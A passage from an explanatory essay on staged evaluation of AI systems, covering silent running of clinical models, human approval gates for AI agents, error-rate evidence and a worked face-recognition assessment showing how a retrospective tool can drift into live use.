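Small changes in AUC can matter to staff. The share of the infection model's warnings that were correct fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, or about 37 false alarms for every correct warning, up from 27. Ötles and colleagues also ran the model on stored records for the second year's patients, and the AUC rose to 0.783, so changes in the patients do not explain the fall. The stored records had taken between a day and a week to reach the research database, with more processing along the way, whereas the live data was less than eight hours old. A model tested on stored records may benefit from information that nobody had when the decision was due.

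The base rate can change too. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that deterioration followed 20.3% of cases in the stored test data but only 10.1% in the silent run. If a model correctly classified 80% of the cases that deteriorated and 80% of those that didn't, about half its warnings would be right in the stored data, but 31% would be right in the silent run.

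Testers also need to count alerts as staff would see them. The sepsis software that Tuttle and colleagues studied scores each patient every 15 minutes. When they judged it once per hospital stay, its AUC was 0.86 and it raised six false alerts for every correct one. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every correct one. The four hospital systems in the other study had better results, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per stay. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing at each hospital, and these differences support that argument.

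Agentic systems can also do worse on new cases. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent run on 884 clinical notes, in which the system did worse than it had on stored notes. Its severity grades matched human review for 62% of the notes.

Public evidence of this kind is rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) covers a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, which follow new patients. Hospitals may have run other tests without registering them.

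### From silent running to limited live use

Silent running cannot show how people will respond to a system's outputs. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, therefore distinguishes silent running from studies in which clinicians see the predictions and researchers measure what changes.

Silent running is also harder for systems whose actions affect what happens next. A trading program's imaginary orders do not move prices. An AI agent that only pretends to send an email never receives the reply, so the test can't show what it would have done next. Its developers also need a realistic test environment.

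The third stage lets people respond to real outputs while a reviewer can still stop each one. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that asks for approval before it submits a form, sends an email or buys something, but not before it types a harmless search. An AI model decides which actions need approval and is told to ask when unsure. The company should record every action that reviewers reject, which helps to estimate p, and every action that the model wrongly let through without asking.

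In the fourth stage, the agent asks for help less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent refers an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the action would cost more than a set limit. Even an agent that is 99% confident would have to ask before permanently deleting a customer's records.

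A short run without errors is weak evidence that a system is ready for the next stage. If the system makes no serious mistake in 300 independent actions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At $10,000 per error, a 1% rate means an expected loss of $100 per action, the same as in the worked cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions without a serious mistake.

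### What an assessor should record

Suppose a supermarket keeps photographs of people it has banned for theft. It could use face recognition to search stored footage after a theft, or to alert a guard when someone who resembles a banned person walks in. The figures in the table are invented.

| What to record | Search after a theft | Alert to a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Action that follows a match | A manager names the person to the police | A guard tells the person to leave |
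| Faces checked each day | 5 | 4,000 |
| Time from match to action | Two days | 30 seconds |
| Prior review, and share of planted errors caught | Two people check separately; 80% | One guard looks at a phone; 40% |
| Worst plausible harm from one error | Wrongful arrest | A public accusation or a struggle |
| Time until someone finds the error | Weeks, once the police investigate | Minutes, if the person can prove who they are |
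| What the shop can undo | The report, but not an arrest | The order to leave, but not the humiliation |
| Cost of waiting | Very little | The person may steal again |
| Who can stop the system | The manager, by the next working day | The guard, immediately |

The assessor should fill in a separate column for each action, even when the software is the same. The entry on what the shop can undo needs particular care. Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing an undo by its consequences, since deleting a report from the shop's computer does not retract it from the police. They also recommend giving each action an identifier, so that the person affected can dispute it without access to the company's internal system.

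### When a retrospective tool starts to drive immediate action

Now suppose the supermarket bought the software only for searches after a theft. A year later, a manager connects it to the entrance cameras and sends the matches to the guards' phones. The software, the photographs and the threshold stay the same, so a procedure that requires a new assessment only for new software would not require one for this change.

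If 1 in 1,000 faces produces a false match, the searches produce one about every 200 days. The two reviewers catch 80% of these, so the shop wrongly reports someone to the police about once every 1,000 days. At the entrance, the same rate produces four false matches a day. A guard who catches 40% of them still wrongly tells two or three customers a day to leave.

The OECD's page on its classification gives a similar reason for assessing the use as well as the technology: face recognition can work very well for phone security but infringe human rights in other contexts. Police can change how they use a technology with very little new equipment, as West Midlands Police did with its body-worn cameras.

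The original assessment should list the changes that require a new one. These include sending outputs to someone who can act on them sooner, removing a reviewer, permitting a new action and greatly increasing the number of cases. After any such change, the supermarket should go back to silent running, in which the guards do not see the cameras' matches, until it knows how many are wrong.

A tool can move from retrospective to live use without any formal decision. Staff who once waited for a second check may start to act on the first result because the software has usually been right. The organisation can detect this by recording when each output appears and when someone acts on it. If the typical gap falls from two days to ten minutes, the tool is now in live use and the old assessment no longer covers it.
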